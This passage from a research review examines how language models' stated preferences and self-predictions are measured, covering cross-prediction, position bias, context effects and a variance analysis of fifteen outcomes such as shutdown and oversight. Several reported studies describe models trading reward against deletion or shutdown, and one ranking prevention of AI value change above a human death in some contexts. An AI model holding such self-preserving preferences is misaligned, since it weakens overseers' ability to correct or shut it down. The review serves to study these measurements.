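More runs reduce sampling noise but don't remove the effect of the question's format. Hung measures that with a generalisability coefficient:

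G = S / (S + F/k + E/(k × n)).

S is the variance in a model's ranking that persists across formats, F is the variance that changes with the format, and E is the remaining variation between runs. The number of formats is k, and the number of runs in each is n. If S is 1, F is 3 and E is 4, then twenty-five runs in one format give a coefficient of 0.24, while five runs in each of five formats give 0.57. The conventional minimum is 0.70 for research and 0.80 for decisions about individual cases. Hung's five formats together reached 0.35.

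Noise can also look like a real effect. Hung generated 200 artificial datasets in which the format made no difference, and analysed them in the same way. On average, 28 per cent of the variance specific to each model still appeared to depend on the format. The figure exceeded 36.5 per cent in 5 per cent of the datasets, so Hung treats any result from real data below that level as uninformative.

### Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge

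A model that beats all these baselines may still be predicting its choices as it would predict any other assistant's. To test for this, researchers use cross-prediction, in which a second model also predicts the first model's choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual version. Researchers train both models on the same records of the first model's behaviour, because the first model can succeed just by learning from those records. If the first model then predicts its own choices with 85 per cent accuracy and the second reaches 80, the 5-point gap is evidence of privileged access, meaning information that an observer trained on the same records lacks. If both reach 85 per cent, there is no such evidence.

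The two models may differ in ability, so Binder and colleagues ran the comparison in both directions. If GPT-4o predicts itself better than Llama predicts it, and Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it, greater ability can't explain both results. They also checked whether the second model needed more examples, and found that its accuracy levelled off well below the first model's.

Researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of self-report. Blandfort and Pawar gave two models the same record of the first model's measured rates and compared their predictions. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models try to identify the temperature setting used to generate a sentence. The model that wrote the sentence guesses once while reflecting on its own output, and both it and a different model also infer the setting from the prompt and the sentence.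 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that an observer can predict a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanations than from another model's.

Song and colleagues object that an advantage in cross-prediction may only reflect similarity, since models that behave alike tend to predict each other well and a model is most similar to itself. Their alternative is to compare model A's answers with the measured behaviour of many other models, and to check whether the answers match A's own behaviour better than similarity alone would predict. Suppose A's answers correlate at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 with the behaviour of three models whose behaviour correlates with A's at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Extending that line to a similarity of 1, which is A's similarity to itself, gives 0.25. If A's answers correlate with its own behaviour at 0.25, similarity accounts for the whole correlation.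 A correlation of 0.35 would leave 0.10 that self-knowledge could explain. The most useful comparisons are with near-copies, such as a version of A trained from a different random starting point.

The generic-subject question, which is about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", needs no second model. If a model's answers about itself correlate with its behaviour at 0.30 and its generic answers at 0.28, asking about "you" has barely improved the prediction. A description full of "you" and "your answer" may lead the model to imagine itself even when the final question is generic, so Blandfort and Pawar also tested versions with the whole description in the third person.

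The cross-model mean is a prediction that doesn't involve asking any model anything. For each situation, the researcher averages the measured rates of the other models. Suppose they pick the creative task in 60, 70, 80, 50 and 40 per cent of runs, on average, in the five situations where our model's rates are 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. The correlation between the two sets is 0.6. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat this as a score that self-prediction has to beat, since the mean comes from measurements the model has never seen. They use it to estimate how much of the model's behaviour is peculiar to it:

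self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation with the cross-model mean and c is the noise ceiling. If c is 0.9, which would take about 47 runs per situation in this example, the share is 1 − (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.56. Dividing by c corrects for noise in the model's measured rates, and squaring turns the correlation into a share of variance. About 44 per cent of the real variation between situations is therefore common to the models, and up to 56 per cent is there for self-knowledge to explain.

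The share depends on which other models are in the pool and on the estimated ceiling. It is also an upper limit, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it could never report. Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to rank their tests. The share ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for a test of whether models break an airline's rules. A failure to find self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence against it on the exam questions and much stronger evidence on the airline test.

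A researcher can also score model A's predictions about itself against model B's behaviour. Suppose A predicts rates of 30, 35, 40, 25 and 20 per cent in the five situations, and these correlate at 0.6 with its own behaviour. If B's actual rates are 60, 70, 80, 50 and 40 per cent, A's predictions correlate perfectly with them, and so describe B better than they describe A. With many models, the researcher can score every model's predictions against every model's behaviour and check whether predictions fit the predictor's own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour.

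Partial correlation shows what a prediction adds once the cross-model mean is known. If r₁ is the prediction's correlation with the model's behaviour, r₂ its correlation with the cross-model mean, and r₃ the correlation between that mean and the behaviour, the partial correlation is

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

Let r₁ be 0.54 and r₃ be 0.6. If the prediction closely follows the cross-model mean, with r₂ = 0.9, the partial correlation is 0, because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If r₂ is only 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.47. The two predictions are equally accurate, but only the second contains information about the model's choices that the cross-model mean does not. Blandfort and Pawar warn that this extra information need not be self-knowledge. A model that reads the test questions carefully may notice features that affect its choices but are not reflected in this pool's average.

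### What a score entitles a researcher to claim

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above the most-common-answer baseline | The predictions distinguish some situations from others | Whether another model could do the same |
| Good calibration | The stated probabilities are right on average | Whether they distinguish one situation from another |
| High correlation across situations | The model ranks the situations roughly correctly | How often it acts in any of them |
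| Low average error | The predicted rates are close to the real ones | Whether the order is right |
| Advantage over a cross-trained model | The model's predictions contain something the shared records didn't teach the other model | Whether similarity accounts for it |
| Advantage over the generic-subject question | Asking about "you" improves the prediction | Whether the model knows this from its own states |
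| Positive partial correlation | The prediction adds to the other models' average behaviour | Whether the addition is specific to this model |

Even the best result on these controls wouldn't show that a model observes its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could beat an outside predictor by simulating itself, which doesn't require it to represent its own processing. Lindsey similarly interprets the cross-prediction results as evidence that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but not as evidence that it is aware of how it uses them.

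*Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. For a short choice, one such process may be to give the model the options and record its pick. A prediction made by self-simulation would then have little advantage over having the model choose, except where nobody can set up the situation.

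A weak correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour is evidence against self-knowledge only if the behaviour varied reliably between situations, some of that variation was specific to the model, and the question described the situations well enough. The event must also be something a model could predict from self-knowledge alone. To predict which of two tasks it will pick, a model needs to know only its own choice, but to predict whether it will answer an exam question correctly, it must also know the right answer.

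## How stable direct choices are

A self-prediction can miss because the target choice was unsteady, even if the model would have chosen as predicted on most other runs.

Suppose a model chooses writing a ghost story over doing 200 temperature conversions. A researcher can test how stable that choice is by repeating the prompt, swapping the order of the options, changing the wording or the answer format, or making the choice part of a larger task, such as writing a school essay. These tests measure different kinds of stability, so the model's choice can change in some of them but not others.

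### Whether the choices fit one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues made an influential case that models' preferences are coherent. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes and found that coherence increased with scale.

They measured confidence as the share of a pair's 20 runs that went to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. It was 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 58.7 per cent for the simulated coin-flipper, which scored above 50 because twenty flips rarely split evenly. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Fitted utilities also predicted the winners of other pairs more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76).

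Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in 20 models from ten providers. More capable models had stronger preferences between tasks, and fewer cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. These predictors did little better than chance at reproducing the choices of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that the ranking isn't just an artifact of the fitting procedure.

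However, the overall fit can be good even when many choices between closely ranked outcomes are inconsistent. The outcomes include receiving a kayak, receiving a horse and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model can put the asteroid last every time without having any steady preference between the kayak and the horse.

### Whether choices follow the stakes

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a different test and found much less coherence. They told a model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, which earned it that many points. In five versions of the test, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time instead. They ran each of eight models 50 times at each of the 11 intensities. A model that weighs the penalty against the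 points should choose 3 less often as the penalty grows.

Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario (10.4 per cent) met the study's standard for a coherent trade-off. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed none. In one of the coherent cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the stated risk of deletion reached 50 per cent.

The 54.2 per cent includes models that never changed their answer, so it doesn't measure instability. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, chose the same way at every intensity in four of the six scenarios. It made no trade-off in those four, but its choices were stable and would be easy to predict.

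The 10.4 per cent figure is probably too low. A model's choice rate counted as coherent only if it never reversed direction across the ten steps between intensities. Fifty runs per intensity are too few for such a strict rule. If a model's true rate fell evenly from 95 to 5 per cent, sampling error alone would produce at least one step in the wrong direction in at least 70 per cent of experiments. GPT-4o's rate moved by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, yet Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as a weak trade-off with an unstable pattern.

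*Incoherent Values?* describes a related test on 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers wrote three worse and three better versions, such as less and more intense happiness lasting ten minutes. Models put pairs of versions in the right order 97.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked models to choose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A better version should never be chosen less often than a worse one, but this held for only 59.5 per cent of rankings.

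Size alone didn't explain the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 60.0 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent in one setting and 41.3 per cent in another. Training seems to matter more. The base version of GLM-4.5, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10.1 per cent, while the trained version scored 70.7 and 79.5 per cent. Sampling error probably lowers all these scores. The alligator comparison used only 20 runs per version, so even a model whose true rate rose evenly from 5 to 95 per cent would fail nearly half the time.

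### Repeating the same prompt

When a researcher repeats a prompt word for word, the model computes essentially the same probabilities and only the random draw differs. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, "A" or "B". For the seven models with public weights, they used the scores of the two tokens to calculate the exact choice rate without repeating the prompt. For the other five, they mostly estimated the rate from 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

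They also proved that this way of choosing is equivalent to the logit model, which economists have long used for human choices. It works like the Thurstonian model, with a slightly different kind of random noise. If u is a token's score and τ is the temperature, then

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = (u_A − u_B) / τ.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the two options are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7.

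After Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options, all twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Their pairwise choices were also mostly transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for several models. The models answered with a single token and no written reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason before choosing.

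### Swapping the options and adding a third

The same models did badly when both options were the same portfolio. An unbiased chooser would pick each letter half the time, but nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95 per cent of their A-or-B probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. This matters more for preference research, where many interesting pairs are close but not identical. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare countries, and the models picked the same winner in both orders in only about 80 per cent of trials.

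Mazeika and colleagues interpret such habits as a way of expressing indifference when a prompt doesn't allow a model to say it has no preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" when it had no clear favourite, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labelled A. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate across many models.

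The better fit supports averaging, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. The model may have a preference that is weaker than its position bias. Suppose its preference for the ghost story is worth 1 unit of log-odds, which by itself would give a choice rate of 73 per cent, and first place is worth 3 units. The model then picks the story 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second. The model looks indifferent because the first option usually wins. The average rate of 55 per cent correctly favours the story but makes the preference look much weaker than it is.

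Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging log-odds instead of rates:

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu_mirror).

Here Δu is A's score minus B's in one order, and Δu_mirror is the same difference after the options swap places. In the example, Δu is 1 + 3 = 4 when the story is A. When the story is B, the position still favours A but the preference now favours B, so Δu_mirror is 3 − 1 = 2. Half the difference between Δu and Δu_mirror is 1, the strength of the preference. The method assumes that position adds the same amount to every comparison. It is also hard to use with only a few sampled choices, because a true rate of 98 per cent will usually produce 10 picks out of 10, which makes the log-odds infinite.

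Adding a third option can also change how a model chooses between the first two, even when the new option is worse than both. Under the logit model, the odds between the first two should stay the same. Buchanan and Foster score how stable these odds are from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change, and their models ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If a model had picked the ghost story over the conversions 80 per cent of the time, a change of that size would either raise the story's share of the choices between those two to 98 per cent or lower it to 21 per cent.

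They conclude that a model's ordering of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability is noticeable mainly when the model is close to indifferent. A model's prediction of how it would choose between two tasks may therefore fail if the actual choice also includes a third task that it would never pick.

### Changing the wording or the answer format

Small changes in wording seem to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with altered spelling and punctuation, rephrased questions, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". The average utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But because the test covered hundreds of very different outcomes, the correlation could be strong even if preferences between outcomes with similar utilities changed.

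Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings of their portfolio question. Both versions of Qwen 3 still preferred the better portfolio every time, but other scores changed. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the score for ignoring an irrelevant third option was 0.32 with the original wording, 0.45 with a compact layout and 0.48 with more neutral phrasing.

The answer format can affect how strong a preference looks. In a small test with twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 either replied in free text or filled in a structured field that forced them to pick. One of the tasks was "do nothing", and its rating served as the zero point. Every task stayed on the same side of zero in both formats, but some ratings changed in size by more than sampling error could explain. This may be because free text gave the models room to reason before choosing.

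Refusals also contributed. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked, including making a deadly virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants, so there were few comparisons for rating those tasks. The structured format produced choices that the models would otherwise have refused to make, and it isn't clear how much those choices reflect the models' preferences.

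Larger changes of format can alter the ranking itself, as Hung found when comparing forced choices with offers of points.

### Changing the task around the choice

People rarely ask a model to choose between A and B without some context, so Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

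In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of contexts for a difference in the choices, and 37 per cent of the 300 tests were statistically significant. They also compared context with other changes, using Llama-3.3-70B:

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
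|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5 per cent of tests would be significant by chance at the threshold used. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect, and three significant results out of 30 are too few to show that paraphrasing had one.

They also repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with 50 outcomes in all five contexts. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, yet 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation stayed high because most of the movement was between similar outcomes. For example, lives saved in different regions changed places, while nuclear war stayed near the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions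 when it was writing a school essay, in two when it was writing the video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

The sizes of the preferences changed more than their order. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ratio of 2.47, an outcome worth twice as much as another in one context could be worth almost five times as much in a different context.

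That figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so it overstates the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55. Sampling error adds to the spread, especially when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

In another check, Mazeika and colleagues found that putting pages of software code before the question hardly affected the utilities. That code had nothing to do with the choice, whereas Trhlik and colleagues told the model to choose as part of the writing task, so the results may not conflict. A model that writes a video script is writing in the user's voice, so a different choice may reflect a guess about what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences. In either case, a prediction that ignores the context may be wrong.

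The neutral prompt is also a context. All five models ranked countries of the Global North higher under the neutral prompt than on average across contexts, and lower than average in the video script. A study that uses only bare questions would therefore get rankings near one end of these models' range. Preferences measured with standard tests may also not carry over to richer settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that such measurements did not consistently predict how models played games with conflicting goals.

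### What the usual corrections can repair

Repeated sampling reduces random error but not position bias. If the ghost story always comes first, a thousand runs will only give a more precise measurement of the preference and the position bias combined.

Randomising the order of the options, or running both orders equally often, stops position from favouring either option on average. It doesn't make individual choices more stable, and it can make a real preference look like indifference, as in the earlier example.

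An "equal" option helps with that ambiguity because an indifferent model can choose it. If GPT-4o chose "equal" for the $3,000 and the car, this would support Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of its tendency to answer "A". However, a model might also choose "equal" to avoid an uncomfortable comparison. Rates measured with the extra option also aren't directly comparable with those from a forced choice.

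None of these corrections accounts for context. Even after randomising the order and asking a question a thousand times without context, a researcher knows only how the model answers without context. Trhlik and colleagues recommend either limiting conclusions to the contexts tested or measuring how much the results vary between them.

### The limit on any prediction

The stability of a choice limits how accurately anyone can predict it, including the model itself. If a model picks an option at rate q, two independent runs agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)². The best prediction always names the likelier option, so its expected accuracy is

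(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For example, if two runs agree 52 per cent of the time, predictions can be right at most 60 per cent of the time on average. The corresponding limit for predicted rates is the noise ceiling.

In a real experiment, GPT-4o's average confidence implies that a forecaster who knew its favourite in every pair, but not the order of the options, could predict at most about 90 per cent of runs correctly. The true limit is slightly lower, because 20 runs tend to exaggerate how one-sided a choice is. A forecaster who also knew the order could do better by predicting "A" whenever GPT-4o has no clear favourite.

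The limit also depends on how much of the context the prediction question includes. Suppose a model picks the ghost story 90 per cent of the time when a user simply offers the two tasks, and 40 per cent of the time when the choice is part of a school assignment. If half the target choices come from each setting and the prediction question doesn't mention the setting, the best answer is always "the story", which is right 65 per cent of the time. If the question does mention the setting, the model can predict the other task for school assignments, and the best possible accuracy rises to 75 per cent. Even a model that could estimate its own choice rates perfectly would therefore score 10 points lower when the question omits the setting.

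## How closely predicted choices match direct choices

When models predict which of two outcomes they will choose, the ranking from their predictions almost exactly matches the ranking from their direct choices. Hung found a correlation of 0.99 between the two rankings, averaged over eight models. But the same models ranked the same outcomes quite differently in other formats, so it isn't clear what the close match means.

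### Fifteen outcomes in five formats

Earlier studies of model preferences reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in outcomes, models and formats, so nobody could tell which difference caused the conflict. Hung kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the format.

All fifteen outcomes concern the model's own situation. Some affect whether it continues to exist, such as shutdown or deletion of its weights. Others affect its freedom (human oversight, leaving a distressing conversation), its work (engaging tasks, repetitive tasks, criticism) or its identity (keeping memories between conversations, running as several copies at once). The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained from the same base model as Llama.

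Every model went through each format five times:

| Format | What the model does | Score for each outcome | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | Thurstonian utility | 2,400 |
| Self-prediction | Predicts a choice it is about to make | Thurstonian utility | 1,200 |
| Numerical intensity scale | Takes or gives up points that come with an outcome, whose intensity is a number | Intensity at which it stops taking the points | 3,000 |
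| Verbal intensity scale | The same, with the intensity in words | The same | 2,400 |
| Exchange rate | States the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another | Logarithm of the rate | 2,400 |

The number of self-prediction calls works out to 30 questions per model in each repeat. Fifteen outcomes make 105 pairs, so the questions left out most pairs, and the Thurstonian fit estimated how the model would have answered them.

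The formats formed two groups, with strong agreement within each group but not between them. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal intensity scales correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical scale and at −0.29 with the verbal one.

### How much of a ranking belongs to the model

To measure the effect of the format, Hung used generalisability theory, a statistical method for finding the sources of differences between scores. Suppose four teachers mark the same thirty essays. The marks differ because some essays are better, some teachers are stricter, and a teacher may like a particular pupil's style. Strictness lowers all of a teacher's marks without changing the ranking of the essays, but taste changes the ranking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*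 (2025) explains that classical test theory puts every source of error into a single term. Generalisability theory estimates each source separately.

A researcher first has to decide what to measure and which conditions to treat as interchangeable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes these as the conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Hung measured each model's ranking of the fifteen outcomes, and treated the five formats as equally acceptable ways to obtain it. The scores came in different units, so Hung standardised them within each combination of model and format. What remained was variation in how the outcomes ranked:

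| Source of variation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 31.1% | A model answers the same format differently on different runs |
| Format and outcome | 29.7% | A format moves an outcome up or down for all models |
| Model, format and outcome | 18.6% | A format moves an outcome up or down for one model in particular |
| Outcome | 17.9% | All models and formats share part of the ranking |
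| Model and outcome | 2.7% | A model's ranking differs from the others' in the same way in every format |

Apart from random variation, only two of these rows describe how preferences differ between models: the 18.6 per cent that changes with the format and the 2.7 per cent that doesn't. Before rounding, the part that changes is 87.6 per cent of the two combined. In Hung's artificial datasets, which contained no effect of format, this share rarely exceeded 36.5 per cent. When Hung left out one format at a time, the share stayed between 81.3 and 93.4 per cent, and leaving out one model at a time gave 78.4 to 92.5 per cent.

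The remaining 12.4 per cent may even be too high. The calculation treats the five formats as separate samples of all possible formats, but two pairs of them are very similar. Some of the agreement between formats could therefore come from those pairs.

The generalisability coefficient was 0.348 with five formats and five repeats. For one format asked once it was 0.051, which Hung presents as the figure for the single-format studies in this field. This is somewhat harsh on those studies, which often repeat their questions many times, but Hung's estimates imply that even unlimited repeats in one format would raise the coefficient only to 0.124. Doubling the repeats in all five formats would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

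These figures are probably imprecise, because Hung's variance estimates come from only five models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety tests of five models, run under four software set-ups, and got a coefficient of 0.251. Resampling the models gave a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879.

The coefficient varied widely between outcomes, which the averages don't show. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so differences between models in how much they favoured it were mostly consistent across formats. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) also had fairly high coefficients. The coefficient was 0 for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. Some Claude models can already end distressing conversations, so their developer has a practical reason to measure that last preference.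 Hung points out that models may still have preferences about an outcome with a coefficient of 0, which means only that these formats couldn't distinguish the models from one another.

A more basic objection is that the calculation counts every disagreement between formats as error, which is right only if the formats measure the same thing. In a forced choice, the model picks the better outcome, while on an intensity scale it says how much of an outcome it will accept in return for points. Someone can think a broken leg is much worse than a cold and still accept a tiny risk of a broken leg for £1,000 but refuse a month of colds for the same sum. If models' answers differ for reasons like this, the 87.6 per cent partly measures how different the questions are.

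### Refusals and other unusable answers

Five of the eight models gave usable answers more than 98 per cent of the time, and Llama did so 91.1 per cent of the time. Claude and Hermes did much worse. Claude often refused, and Hermes gave usable answers only 37.1 per cent of the time. Hermes mostly produced text that Hung's program couldn't read as an answer, and 32.4 per cent of its responses reached the length limit.

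Refusals also depended on the question. Models refused 8.6 per cent of the exchange-rate prompts, and even the usable answers did not always produce a ranking. Claude gave a rate of exactly zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini did so on 96 per cent.

The variance calculation requires a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repeat, so Hung had to leave out Hermes, Claude and Llama. The 87.6 per cent figure therefore covers only the five models that answered most reliably. The correlations between formats, including the 0.99, use averages over all eight models.

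### What the 0.99 leaves open

The match between predictions and choices rules out a large prediction error that the eight models had in common. For example, if models generally predicted that they would accept human oversight but then tended to choose against it, the two average rankings would differ and the correlation would be lower.

Errors that differ between models are another matter, because they can cancel out. Here are the utilities of two invented models:

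| Outcome | A's choices | A's predictions | B's choices | B's predictions | Average choices | Average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging work | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Free time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Criticism | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shutdown | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Averaged across models, predictions and choices match perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But for each model separately, the correlation is 0. Model A likes engaging work best but predicts that it will like free time best, and model B makes the opposite mistake.

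The errors of eight real models are unlikely to cancel out so neatly. It is more plausible that every model predicts what a typical assistant would choose. The average prediction would then match the average choice, but each model would miss whatever is unusual about itself. The predictions might still look accurate when each model is checked separately, because the models resemble each other. Among the five models in the variance calculation, the rankings correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95.

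Averaging also removes random variation. Hung estimates that a single model's rankings from two runs of the same format would correlate at roughly 0.69, or 0.92 if each ranking were an average of five repeats. So the correlation between an individual model's predictions and its choices probably wouldn't reach 0.99 even if the two formats were identical. Hung kept all the responses, so it should be possible to calculate the correlation for each model and how often a prediction about a pair matched the choice from that pair. Those results would be much more informative about self-prediction than the 0.99 correlation is.

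Even a perfect match for every model might only mean that the models made each choice and reported it as their prediction, which Hung's design did not prevent. Because reasoning was on, the models could even write out the choice before giving their prediction. Hung left reasoning on because Gemini rejected every call without it and Hermes hit the length limit more often in a trial without it.

The choices also had no consequences for the models. Hung planned another format, in which the choice was part of a task and one option carried a drawback or reward, but didn't build it in time. Wang and colleagues ran a similar kind of test by making models carry out the tasks they picked. Without such a test, the 0.99 correlation compares two kinds of answer to a hypothetical question. If models make themselves sound more agreeable than they are in both, the correlation won't show it.

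### When two methods share an error

Two tests can give similar results because they use similar methods, regardless of what they measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way for psychologists to detect this. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

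Suppose a psychologist measures people's sociability and diligence with a questionnaire and by asking their colleagues. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire and will score high on both traits, so the two questionnaire scores will correlate even if sociable people are no more diligent than others. Colleagues' ratings don't share this problem. If they match the questionnaire scores for sociability, that is much better evidence than a match between two questionnaires.

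*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the idea to 56 tests of AI systems and breaks it into three checks. First, measurements of the same thing should correlate strongly even when the methods differ. Second, they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different things. Third, if measurements of different things correlate more than expected when they share a method, the method is probably responsible.

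The correlation of 0.99 can't show how much of the scores reflects the model's preferences, because both formats could bring out the same habit. Suppose an outcome's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the model's preference, a habit that the format brings out (such as favouring whatever sounds more responsible), and noise. Let P, H and N be their shares of the variance, so that P + H + N = 1. Two formats that bring out the same habit will correlate at P + H, while two that bring out unrelated habits will correlate at P. If the habit is the same, a correlation of 0.99 means that P + H = 0.99, so P could be anything from 0 to 0.99.

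Finding P requires a format with different habits. If the numerical intensity scale is such a format, its correlation of 0.01 with forced choice implies that P is almost 0, and that forced choice and self-prediction agree entirely because of a shared habit. That conclusion is probably too strong, because flaws in the scale may explain the low correlation. Ranking outcomes by where a model stops taking points assumes that an intensity of 5 means the same for every outcome. For four of the fifteen outcomes, the scale varied a probability, a delay, a duration or a number of things instead of intensity. When Hung left those four out, the share of model-specific variation that depends on the format fell from 87.6 to 77.7 per cent.

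### Predicting a choice made without some of the facts

Self-prediction is easier to distinguish from choosing when the model can't simply make the choice it is asked to predict. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, introduced the term hypothetical consistency for a model's ability to predict what it would output in another context. They gave four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 the beginning of a text and five possible continuations, and asked which continuation the model itself would write. The three smaller versions did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and the largest scored between 26 and 37 per cent.

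Those models are now very old, and Binder and colleagues later showed that training can improve this ability. Pres (2026) argues in *Position* for training models to be consistent more generally, including with their descriptions of their own behavior. Such training could make a model's predictions accurate by changing its choices to match them.

Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that language models, like people, are bad at estimating what they would have thought without a piece of information. This matters for fairness, for example when an employer tries to judge a job application as if they didn't know the applicant's sex.

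The study tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. A ninth version left out both race and gender. The model's answer to the ninth version is the target choice, because it is what the model decides without that information. The study then gave the model the prompts that stated race and gender, and asked what it would have decided if it hadn't been told them.

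They measured each answer by the log-odds of "yes" over "no", and calculated how far it was from the target choice on average:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version without race and gender | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

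Asking models to predict their own choices gave the worst match to their target choices. Models came closer when they answered directly, with race and gender visible and no attempt to ignore them. The self-prediction question also made models much more likely to say "yes", especially in scenarios where they would otherwise have said "no".

Gaps in log-odds can make the mismatch between predicted and direct choices look worse than it is. A change from 5 to 14 raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3 per cent to nearly 100, which hardly matters, but a change of the same size from −4 to 5 raises it from 1.8 to 99.3 per cent and reverses the decision. The averages don't distinguish between these two kinds of change. The wording of the question may also have pushed the models towards "yes", whatever information they had about the person.

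When the models had a version without race and gender in the same conversation, and were supposed to consider only that version, their answers no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group. But their individual answers were still further from the target choices than with no instruction, as the table shows. On average, GPT-4.1 was too likely to say "yes" and Qwen too likely to say "no", whoever the person was.

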